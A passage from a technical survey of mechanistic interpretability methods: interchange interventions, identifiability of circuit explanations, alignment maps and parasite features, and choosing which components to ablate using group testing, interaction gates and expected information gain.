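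Step 3 is ordinary activation patching, but it tests whether the output moves to a particular predicted answer instead of measuring how far it moves, as a patching sweep does. Neither original run produced that answer here, so the network can't have passed the test by copying the answer from one of them.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of such tests in which network and algorithm agree:

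$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{e \sim P}\big[\,\text{network's output under } e = \text{algorithm's output under } e\,\big]$$

$P$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws the interventions, including the base and source inputs.

The source input determines which algorithms a test can distinguish. Suppose the base input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and we interchange a group of activations halfway through the network. These activations might record whether the giver is the first or second person named (the order account), already hold the name to be output (the name account), or play no part. The table gives the output each of these three accounts predicts after the interchange.

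| Source sentence | Order account | Name account | No part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | John | Bob | Mary |
| Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | John | Mary |

With equal priors and no noise, the Alice and Bob source has an expected information gain of 1.585 bits and identifies which account is correct. The other source, the corrupted sentence from the standard patching experiment, has an expected gain of 0.918 bits. It can show whether the activations matter, but not whether they hold an order or a name.

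### Known weights, constructed likelihoods

A researcher with a trained network has its complete wiring diagram, whereas a biologist who studies gene regulation has to infer the wiring. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, and that we can measure and set its activations exactly. The weights determine the outcome of every possible ablation, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out all the outcomes without learning anything new about the network.

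Usually, no simplified account of a mechanism is exactly right. GPT-2 Small gets a few Mary and John sentences wrong that an algorithm that solves the task would get right, and any one of them can refute the algorithm as an exact description. Researchers instead want to know which account is nearly right. Bayes' rule requires a probability for every outcome under every account, and calling an account "nearly right" doesn't specify those probabilities, so the researcher has to construct them.

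One simple way is to allow for a fixed rate of misses. Write $h(e)$ for the output that account $h$ predicts in experiment $e$, and $K$ for the number of possible outputs. Then set

$$p(y \mid h, e) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } y = h(e) \\ \varepsilon/(K-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is enough to compute expected information gain, but the accounts don't determine $\varepsilon$. If both sources in the table have a miss rate of 5% and the only possible outputs are the names, the Alice and Bob source gains 1.25 bits and the Mary and John source gains 0.65. A researcher might reasonably suspect that activations from the Alice and Bob sentence disrupt the run more, because its names are new, and assume a 30% miss rate for that source. Its gain then falls to 0.40 bits, and the Mary and John source ranks higher even though it can't separate the order account from the name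 account.

The formula also doesn't specify how to combine repeated tests. Suppose the researcher runs 100 interchanges with sources like Alice and Bob, and the output matches the order account 80 times and the name account 20 times. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and independent errors, each match multiplies the odds in favor of the matching account by 18, so the final odds for the order account are $18^{60}$, or about $10^{75}$ to 1. A sample of 100 sentences from one template doesn't justify that much confidence. The odds also compare only these two accounts, so they could be just as lopsided if both were wrong.

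Under Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction, a researcher must specify a measure of similarity between outcomes, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities as one number. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict must also set a cutoff. For example, an algorithm that matches the network on 95% of interchanges but always fails on one rare sentence pattern scores well if the statistic is the average and badly if it is the worst case.

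Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the scoring rule matters when evaluating circuits. They took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, made alternatives of the same size by swapping some of the parts, and scored each circuit in two ways. The first score was faithfulness, here meaning how close the circuit's output distribution is to the intact model's when everything outside the circuit is given replacement values. The second was behaviour on new prompts, measured mostly by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For this second score, the replacement values always came from other prompts.

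When faithfulness was also measured with values from other prompts, the more faithful circuit behaved worse in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of rivals, depending on the task. On the year-completion task, replacing the outside signals with zeros raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in those pairs the more faithful circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Among circuits found by ACDC and three other automated methods, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4% even without zeros.

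Some disagreement is expected because matching a whole distribution and matching the top answer are different goals. The behaviour score also comes from an intervention, so it isn't neutral either. But in the year task the circuits and their behaviour scores stayed the same, so the jump to 53.4% came from the replacement value alone. A posterior based on faithfulness would often have favoured a different circuit depending on that value. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the altered inputs that the retained components receive. They selected 100 persistent misrankings, and restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of them.

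### When no permitted experiment helps

Suppose two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability in every experiment the researcher is able or willing to run. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives

$$\frac{p(h_1 \mid y, e)}{p(h_2 \mid y, e)} = \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)} \cdot \frac{p(y \mid h_1, e)}{p(y \mid h_2, e)} = \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)}$$

The second factor is always 1, so no permitted experiment changes the odds between the two hypotheses, however often the researcher repeats it. The expected information gain about which one is true is therefore 0 for every permitted experiment. This is worse than the two-head example, where the double ablation was uninformative but the researcher could still run the single ablations.

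Hypotheses related in this way form an equivalence class. A mechanism is identifiable if its class has no other member, so that unlimited data from the permitted experiments would single it out. Write $c$ for the class to which a hypothesis belongs. The prior entropy then splits into two parts:

$$H[p(h)] = H[p(c)] + \sum_c p(c)\, H[p(h \mid c)]$$

Experiments can reduce uncertainty about which class contains the true hypothesis, but not about which hypothesis within that class is true. If eight equally likely hypotheses fall into classes of four, two, one and one, the total uncertainty is 3 bits, of which 1.75 concern the class. If the true hypothesis is in the class of four, 2 bits of uncertainty will remain however many experiments the researcher runs.

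The classes depend on which experiments the researcher permits. If ablating A is the only permitted experiment in the two-head example, "A alone" and "both needed" form one class, and "B alone" and "either suffices" form another. If the researcher also permits ablating B, the two experiments together separate all four hypotheses.

### Counting the accounts that survive

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They asked which logic gates the network used and where, and tried answering these two questions in either order, since interpretability researchers do both.

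Researchers searched in two ways for explanations of how a network computes XOR. They first started from circuits, running each possible subnetwork on its own and keeping the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 readings on average. They then started from algorithms, taking two candidates out of 56 formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm. The two searches produced 45,702 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

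If all the accounts are equally likely at the start, there are about 15.5 bits of uncertainty. If each yes-or-no experiment could split the remaining accounts evenly, 16 experiments would be enough to find the right one. So the large number of accounts isn't the main obstacle, provided that such experiments exist and every account predicts their results.

Experiments that could separate the 85 circuit-based accounts may well exist. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking the answers on XOR's four input combinations. They didn't intervene on the intact network in that part of the study. All 85 circuits can compute XOR by themselves, so they are rivals only as accounts of what the intact network relies on, which running a subnetwork alone doesn't test. The 159 placements are a more serious problem for the method because they had already passed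 every interchange test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training one network on more gates at once reduced the counts, up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made such a count for a language model, and it would be infeasible.

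Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity or sparsity in their experiments. In Bayesian terms, a preference for simplicity is part of the prior. Within an equivalence class, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, so a researcher who picks the simplest member is relying on the prior rather than on experimental results.

### Restricting the maps

In the shapes example, each variable had its own neurons. In most networks, researchers expect a variable to be spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes. They therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and make the interchange in those coordinates. They train the map so that the network's outputs under interchange match the algorithm's as often as possible.

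Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input leaves a distinct trace in each layer and that some activation in each layer produces each output. Roughly, the map can then identify the original input, compute the algorithm's answer, and write in an activation that produces it. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, so the experiment can't separate the algorithms for the task, which all fall into one equivalence class.

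The effect also appears with maps that can be trained in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the order account of the Mary and John task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training.

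The non-linear maps did fail one test. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Claiming that some map makes this network match rules out almost nothing, but a particular map, trained and then frozen, makes predictions that can be tested on new names. A Bayesian could also average over maps instead of taking the best one, which would penalise a family of maps flexible enough to fit anything. But that requires a prior over maps, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

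Most researchers use only linear maps because they hypothesize that networks encode information linearly. If the variable in question is encoded linearly, this restriction removes many false matches, but not all. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a counterexample from a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The paper adds a neuron to the model that records the subject's gender but can't affect anything because it has no outgoing connections. The supposed gender variable is a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. An interchange along the mixed direction picks up the difference in gender and writes part of it into the number direction. Replacing "man" with "woman" then turns "is" into "are", so the test wrongly confirms an algorithm in which gender determines whether the verb is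 plural.

They call this a parasite feature. They also found examples in trained models, for agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the constructed model, changing the gender neuron alone would reveal the error, because the verb stays the same, which shows that gender doesn't control it. The result would be harder to interpret in a trained model, where the direction that separates the genders may have some effects of its own.

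*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two causal models can agree under all corresponding interventions even when this agreement doesn't show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. Only an alignment specifies those locations, so the hypothesis has to include one.

### Widening the permitted interventions

The other way to shrink an equivalence class is to allow more experiments. Switching from the Mary and John source to the Alice and Bob source did this by adding a new input. A researcher can also intervene on several variables at once, record intermediate activations as well as the final output, or set activations to values that no input produces. Interchange interventions don't include the last of these. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that passing every interchange test amounts to a full constructive abstraction,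 in which each variable has its own part of the network, but only over a restricted set of states. Passing these tests therefore doesn't establish that the hypothesis and the network agree on other states.

More extreme interventions don't always separate more hypotheses. If a neuron's output levels off at large inputs, hypotheses that differ in the normal range may predict the same result at the extremes. Results at the extremes also describe states the network never enters on its own.

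*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It starts with a set of candidate accounts, runs the lowest-cost permitted intervention for which any two of them predict different results, discards the candidates that predicted incorrectly, and repeats. It stops when no permitted intervention within a cost limit can separate the remaining candidates. If the original set included the true account, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the network's response to every permitted intervention within the limit, including those that were never run. Raising the limit can separate candidates that were indistinguishable under the lower one.

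The researchers tested the method on 18 networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the network outputs whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the images available to the auditor, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that used shape and one that used colour could give identical answers. The researchers recoloured or swapped digits, and larger colour changes were penalised more heavily. Reaching agreement to within 0.05 in output probability took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The set of candidate accounts contained the true one for 96% of the images, and for those images the guarantee held in all 1,728 runs.

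The average cost was 4.0, compared with 5.3 for choosing at random among interventions on which the survivors disagreed and 33.9 for choosing at random among all interventions. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping interventions that couldn't separate the survivors, and much less came from choosing well among the rest. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew in advance where the variables were. Each network processed every digit separately and summarised it in a single unit. The guarantee fails without warning when no candidate is right. In three networks built so that none was, 97% of the runs that used internal interventions at the highest cost limit ended in a false guarantee.

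In terms of expected information gain, the stopping rule is to stop when every permitted experiment has an expected gain of 0. Khanzadeh and colleagues warn that this works only if the calculation covers the whole set of hypotheses. A thousand circuits sampled from the posterior may all predict the same result for an ablation, even though circuits left out of the sample predict different results. They also prove that deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given resource limit is NP-complete in general. The problem becomes tractable if the researcher limits how many components an intervention may change, as with the 10,440 single and double ablations in GPT-2 Small.

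### Accepting a class as the answer

A researcher may also decide that there is nothing more to find than the class of explanations that experiments cannot separate. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position that accepts several explanations at once, as long as each lets people predict or control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Some of the competing circuits found in neural networks do seem to differ only in how they describe the network, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges did the same computation.

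In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without working out what it is. They copy one network and alter the parts of the copy outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether the original network's internal representations are closer to those of the copy or to those of the other network. The score is 1 if each is closer about half the time, as should happen when the two networks share an interpretation, and 0 if the copy is always closer.

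Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01. On the Mary and John task, models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, scored much higher with one another (0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other) than models from different families did (0.13). This fits earlier work that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But the method needed those circuits as its starting point, because the user has to know which parts of a model are safe to alter. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar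 to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

Whether a class is a good enough answer depends on what the researcher wants to do next. If the plan is to delete head B, two accounts that agree about the effect of deleting it are interchangeable, even if they differ otherwise. But accounts that agree on every permitted experiment can still disagree about interventions outside that set. In one of the digit networks, Khanzadeh and colleagues determined the response to every permitted colour within 0.5 of the original, but beyond that distance the surviving accounts allowed any response.

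## Choosing which components to ablate

There are 10,440 ways to ablate one or two attention heads in GPT-2 Small. A study of single neurons starts with tens of thousands of components, even without counting pairs. Researchers reduce these numbers by ablating components in groups, by fitting a statistical model of how components combine, and by discarding most components based on a score that takes little compute. Only one of the methods in this section, ShaplEIG, computes expected information gain (EIG), and nobody has published a test of it on a network's internals. The others choose ablations by a fixed rule or by estimated effect size, but EIG helps explain when those rules work or fail.

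### Group tests with even odds

Group testing finds a few important items among many by testing them in groups and splitting the groups that respond. Suppose that exactly one of eight heads, each equally likely, is needed for a behaviour, and that ablating a group breaks the behaviour exactly when the group contains that head. Ablating a single head breaks the behaviour with probability 1/8, which gives an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.544 bits. Ablating four heads together breaks it with probability 1/2, which gives 1 bit. Three tests that each halve the remaining heads always find the right one, while testing heads one at a time can take seven.

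Without noise, the EIG of a yes-or-no test is just the entropy of its outcome, so the best group is the one whose result is closest to a coin flip. If each component is important with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $g$ components responds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^g$$

which is about one half when $g \approx 0.69/p$. One of the searches described below had to find 38 important neurons among 43,008 candidates. At that rate, the best first group has about 780 neurons and an EIG of 1 bit, compared with 0.01 bits for ablating one neuron.

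There are about $2^{436}$ ways to choose 38 neurons from 43,008. If all are equally likely, no sequence of yes-or-no tests can identify the right set in fewer than 436 tests on average. The usual estimate for group testing with $k$ important items among $N$ is

$$k \log_2 \frac{N}{k} + k$$

The formula gives about 420 tests here, compared with 43,008 single ablations. The estimate is slightly below the minimum because the formula ignores constant factors, but it still shows the scale of the reduction.

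The best group size depends on how likely each component is to be important, so a researcher with some prior evidence should use smaller groups where that probability is higher. A component with a 50% chance of being important is worth ablating alone.

All of this assumes that a group responds if and only if it contains an important component. Ablations in a real network can violate both parts of this assumption.

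### How MechaRule searches

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) tried MechaRule, a group-testing method for neurons, on three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. In their arithmetic task, they give the model two whole numbers below 300 and an operator, and check whether its answer is right. MechaRule's search has six steps.

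1. Separate the prompts that the model originally answers correctly from those it answers wrongly, and run a separate search on each set.
2. Within each set, divide the prompts by a simple rule that helps to predict success, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3". Take up to 64 prompts that match the rule and up to 64 that don't.
3. Make a list of candidate neurons with the averaged-gradient version of attribution patching.
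4. Ablate all the candidates in one layer together, replacing each activation with its mean, while the model writes its answer. Measure the flip rate, the share of answers that change from right to wrong (or from wrong to right in the other search), for each group of prompts.
5. Compute an upper confidence bound for each of the two flip rates and take the larger bound.
6. If this bound is below 0.2, discard the whole group of neurons. Otherwise split the group in two and repeat steps 4 and 5 on each half, down to single neurons. Keep every single neuron whose bound is at least 0.2.

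MechaRule uses an upper confidence bound rather than the observed rate alone because a group that flips 9% of 64 answers might flip 20% of all such answers. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is roughly the highest true rate compatible with the observed count at a chosen confidence level. With the published settings and 64 prompts of each kind, 6 flips give a bound just under 0.2 and 7 flips give one just over it. The search therefore discards a group only if it flips at most 6 answers on each kind of prompt. As a result, the search keeps some unimportant groups and runs extra tests.

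Sovrano and colleagues trace one such search in Qwen2-7B. After they ablated a group of 475 neurons in one early layer, the model still got at most 1% of its originally correct answers right. Ablating only the first half of the group, 238 neurons, had the same effect, while ablating only the second half left more than 80% of those answers correct. Splitting the first half further led to a single neuron whose ablation alone left at most 3% correct. Because the search also kept splitting the second half, it found important neurons there too, though their effects were much smaller.

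The search with 38 important neurons on Qwen2-1.5B reportedly used 2.63% of the ablations in a full sweep, or about 1,130, compared with the estimate of 420. Part of the difference comes from testing both halves of every group that responds. If a group responds and its first half doesn't, the second half must contain an important neuron under the assumptions of group testing, so testing it has an EIG of 0. A search that runs these tests anyway can need about 850 ablations in total. The cautious bound probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

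MechaRule splits groups of neurons into equal halves, except at the first split, which separates positive from negative gradient scores. It does not compute EIG or assign probabilities to neurons. An equal split gives even odds only if the group contains one important neuron that is equally likely to be in either half.

Sovrano and colleagues prove that the search will, with high probability, reach every important neuron if two conditions hold. The search must divide the total risk of error among all the groups it tests, and every group that contains an important neuron must have a flip rate of at least 0.2. Their experiments don't meet the first condition. Dividing the risk made the bounds so loose that the search could discard few groups, so the researchers used the same confidence level for every group.

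### Breaking right answers and repairing wrong ones

To check the second condition, Sovrano and colleagues also ablated every candidate neuron individually, using one rule for each model. They counted a neuron as important if ablating it flipped at least 20% of the answers on either kind of prompt. The table compares these results with those of the group search on the same candidates.

| Model | Original answers | Important neurons found | Found among those with flip rates of 0.5 or more | Ablations, as share of full sweep |
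|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | correct | 120 of 160 | 48 of 48 | 1.96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | correct | 38 of 38 | 17 of 17 | 2.63% |
| GPT-J-6B | correct | 298 of 398 | 24 of 24 | 4.06% |
| Qwen2-7B | wrong | 11 of 168 | 1 of 3 | 1.46% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | wrong | 3 of 23 | 0 of 1 | 0.42% |
| GPT-J-6B | wrong | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 0.41% |

On originally correct answers, the search found 77% of the important neurons, including all those with flip rates of 0.5 or more. Of the 140 it missed, 131 had flip rates below 0.3. On originally wrong answers, it found 12% of the important neurons. It did better on wrong answers in GPT-J-6B than in the other two models, but GPT-J-6B had only 16 important neurons for those answers, and half of them were strong. GPT-J-6B also solves only 2% of the arithmetic prompts, so its results for correct answers cover a small and possibly unusual set.

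The gap probably arises because ablating a whole group can hide the effect of ablating one of its members. If ablating one neuron ruins an answer, ablating 200 others along with it will rarely restore the answer, so the search still detects an effect. Corrections are easier to lose. Suppose that ablating a certain neuron corrects 30% of the wrong answers, but that ablating the rest of its group as well ruins 95% of those corrections. Ablating the group then corrects only 1.5% of the wrong answers, and the search discards the group, including the important neuron. In the layer of Qwen2-7B described above, ablating 475 neurons left almost no answer correct, which would hide nearly any correction that came from ablating just one of them.

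Sovrano and colleagues report that group effects could be weak for wrong answers even where single neurons had clear effects. This fits the small number of ablations their searches used. The search on Qwen2-1.5B stopped after about 180 ablations because it had discarded most of its groups while they were still large.

A researcher who chose groups by EIG would have the same problem unless the likelihood allowed for it. Suppose that a group has an even chance of containing an important neuron, but responds only 10% of the time when it does. Its EIG is 0.05 bits instead of 1. That is about five times the EIG of ablating one neuron at random, so large groups could still be the better choice. But a researcher who wrongly expected every group with an important neuron to respond would take each group that didn't respond as proof that all its members were unimportant, and would never test them again.

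### Interactions and gates

Groups hide effects because components interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Write $d(S)$ for the share of a behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates the set $S$. The interaction of two components is

$$I_{AB} = d(AB) - d(A) - d(B)$$

The AND and OR gates from patching experiments are the extreme cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each component contributes its own part.

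| Gate | $d(A)$ | $d(B)$ | $d(AB)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR (either suffices) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER (equal shares) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating every pair would reveal these gates, but Chen and colleagues need only two ordinary circuit searches. One starts from the clean run and corrupts edges, and the other starts from the corrupted run and restores them. Edges that only the corrupting search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the restoring search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates.

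They checked this classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing one edge classified as AND did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

The choice of search algorithm affects which edges a search can find. When attribution patching corrupts edges, it misses OR gates entirely, because its gradient measures the effect of a small change to one edge while the other is intact. ACDC finds one of the two edges in each OR gate. It deletes whichever edge it tests first, then keeps the other because the gate's output now depends on it.

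The method assumes that each component combines its inputs through one type of gate. If a component instead computes "(A and B) or C", corrupting any single input in the clean run does not change its output, and restoring a single input in the corrupted run changes it only if that input is C. Testing one edge at a time therefore misses A and B in both the clean and corrupted runs. The two searches must also return circuits of about the same size, or the comparison will misclassify ADDER edges as one of the other types.

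A Bayesian researcher could use group tests to look for OR gates and choose the tests by their EIG, which Chen and colleagues do not compute. Suppose that ablating 20 heads one by one has no effect, and that each of the 190 pairs has a 2% chance of being an OR gate. Ablating one pair then has an EIG of 0.14 bits. Ablating nine of the heads together tests 36 pairs at once and has a nearly even chance of breaking the behaviour, so its EIG is almost 1 bit. As before, this works only if ablating the other heads in the group doesn't hide the effect of ablating the pair. The result could also be misleading if three or more of the heads back each other up, since ablating all of them would break the behaviour although no pair was responsible.

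In GPT-2 Small, the OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while the AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. (A component may also take over only after another has been ablated, which is known as self-repair.)

### Estimating many interactions at once

Pairs are only the simplest interactions. To describe every possible joint effect, one can write the outcome of ablating a set $S$ as

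$$f(S) = \sum_T c_T\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of components and $|S \cap T|$ is the number of components in both sets. This is a Fourier expansion for yes-or-no choices. The coefficient $c_T$ measures how much the members of $T$ matter jointly, beyond the effects of smaller sets. With 144 heads there are $2^{144}$ coefficients, far too many to estimate separately.

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are far from zero. If so, measurements on suitably chosen overlapping sets of components are enough to recover the large coefficients without testing every combination. *ProxySPEX* (Butler et al., 2025) adds the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, so that if three components matter jointly, smaller subsets of the three usually matter too. It removes several components at a time, fits many small decision trees to the resulting outputs, and reads the important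 interactions off the trees. This method needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

Butler and colleagues mainly applied the method to parts of the input, where it reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. They also applied it to attention heads in a question-answering task and found interactions both within and between layers. Using these interactions let them remove more heads than scoring the heads one by one did. This is direct evidence that designs that detect interactions can be useful inside a language model, although it comes from pruning and not from deciding between explanations of a mechanism.

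AND and OR gates satisfy the hierarchical assumption. For an OR gate of two heads, the coefficients for A, for B and for the pair all have size 1/4. Head A has a nonzero coefficient because the sum includes the cases where B is ablated, in which A matters. Two heads that cancel each other out would violate the assumption, because the behaviour breaks when only one is ablated but survives when both are. The coefficients for A and B are then 0 and only the pair has a large one, so a method that looks for joint effects only among components with individual effects could miss it.

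Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX computes EIG, but both need outcomes that vary from one ablated set to the next. If a researcher ablated half of GPT-2 Small's heads at a time, the behaviour would probably break on almost every run, and the results would reveal little about interactions between heads.

### Information about Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, summarises a component's effects in one number. Let $P$ be the set of $p$ components and $\nu(S)$ the outcome when only the components in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

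$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{p\binom{p-1}{|S|}}\,\big[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big]$$

Each term in square brackets is the change in the outcome from adding $i$ to a set of intact components. The formula averages these changes over all sets of a given size, then averages the results over the sizes. An exact calculation requires the outcome for all $2^p$ sets.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses which sets to measure by their EIG about the Shapley values. It models the unknown function $\nu$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unmeasured outcome from similar measured ones and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Two sets count as similar if they differ in few components, and the model learns from the data how much weight to give each component in that comparison.

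The Shapley values are weighted sums of outcomes, so their joint distribution is Gaussian too and EIG has an exact formula. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the predicted outcome for a set, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $q$ the part of the variance that would vanish if the researcher knew all the Shapley values. Then

$$\text{EIG}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{s^2 + \sigma^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2 - q}$$

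If the Shapley values determine the outcome completely, $q = s^2$ and this becomes the formula for a single Gaussian measurement. If an outcome is highly uncertain for reasons unrelated to the Shapley values, $q$ is close to 0 and the measurement is almost useless.

Computing the formula directly requires a table with an entry for every pair of the $2^p$ sets. Rundel and colleagues found a shortcut that takes on the order of $p^4 + t^3$ steps, where $t$ is the number of sets measured so far. The algorithm starts with $p+1$ sets. It then repeatedly checks either all the remaining sets or up to 1,024 candidates, measures the one with the highest EIG, and refits the model.

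Earlier results affect the next choice only through refitting, which changes the weights on the components. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty depends only on which sets the researcher has measured and not on the outcomes, so the researcher could plan the whole series of experiments in advance.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 problems with 8 to 101 items each. The items were input features, portions of training data, hyperparameters (settings of a learning algorithm) and patches of images, but not internal components of a network. On every problem, ShaplEIG was about as accurate as the best competing method or better, except for short stretches in which a competitor was slightly more accurate.

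They also kept the same Gaussian process and changed only how they chose sets. Maximising EIG about the quantity of interest did well. Picking the set with the most uncertain outcome, which is equivalent to maximising EIG about the whole function $\nu$, often did worse than picking at random.

With GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, the problem would be slightly larger than any of these. The calculation should still be feasible, but ShaplEIG suits experiments that take a lot of compute, such as retraining a model, and ablations take little. ShaplEIG also assumes that similar sets give similar outcomes, which may not hold near an AND gate, where one more ablation breaks the behaviour.

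Shapley values are a poor way to tell gates apart, because both heads have a Shapley value of 0.5 in an AND gate, an OR gate and an ADDER gate with equal shares. A researcher who wants to identify the gate could instead compute EIG about the interaction $I_{AB}$. The interaction is also a weighted sum of outcomes, so the exact formula would still apply.

### Searching for the most effective set

Sometimes a researcher only wants a set of components with a large joint effect. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that a joint effect can differ from the sum of the separate effects. They patched pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small and subtracted the two separate effects from the joint one. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others.

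Trying every set is impossible, so they turn the choice into a continuous one. Each component $i$ gets a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

$$\bar{h}_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

where $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input and $h'_i$ is its activation from a run on a different prompt. At 0 the component works as usual and at 1 the patch replaces its output completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to increase the effect on a chosen measure, such as gender bias. A penalty gradually pushes the dials towards 0 or 1 and limits how many can end at 1.

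On GPT-2 Medium and a test of gender bias, this method was 1.76 times as fast as scoring every component separately and taking the top ones, and it found a set with a larger effect. It was also 229 times as fast as a greedy search that adds one component at a time, and its result was nearly as good. Because the dials move together, this method can account for interactions between components, which a ranking of single components cannot.

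Yan and colleagues assume that the effects of partial patches indicate the effects of full patches. An OR gate is a difficult case because slightly patching one component may have no effect while the other is intact. Their method returns a single set of components without probabilities, and it does not compute EIG.

### Screening before exact ablation

Most searches begin with a list of candidate components, and no later experiment can recover a component that was left off the list. A good screening score therefore has to predict the effect of intervening on a component.

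Scores based only on activations often fail to predict the effect of ablating a component. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines this problem for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Researchers commonly look for features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour, then ablate or amplify them. Guo and colleagues prove that researchers cannot, in general, determine the effect of such an intervention by observing ordinary runs, because the intervention can push the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally.

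If two activations are always equal in ordinary runs but the output depends only on the second, the first predicts the output perfectly in those runs, yet changing it alone has no effect.

Guo and colleagues tested two ways to predict whether ablating a feature in four language models would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. A linear fit to the activations was right for 17% to 35% of the ablations that had an effect, and gradients were right for 91% to 97%. The linear fit did worse than a coin flip because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It used only the activations at the last token, and many of the features were active only at earlier tokens.

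Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, for every model and task. But the gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. When features were amplified to five times the largest observed activation, the gradient prediction was off by more than half its size in most cases.

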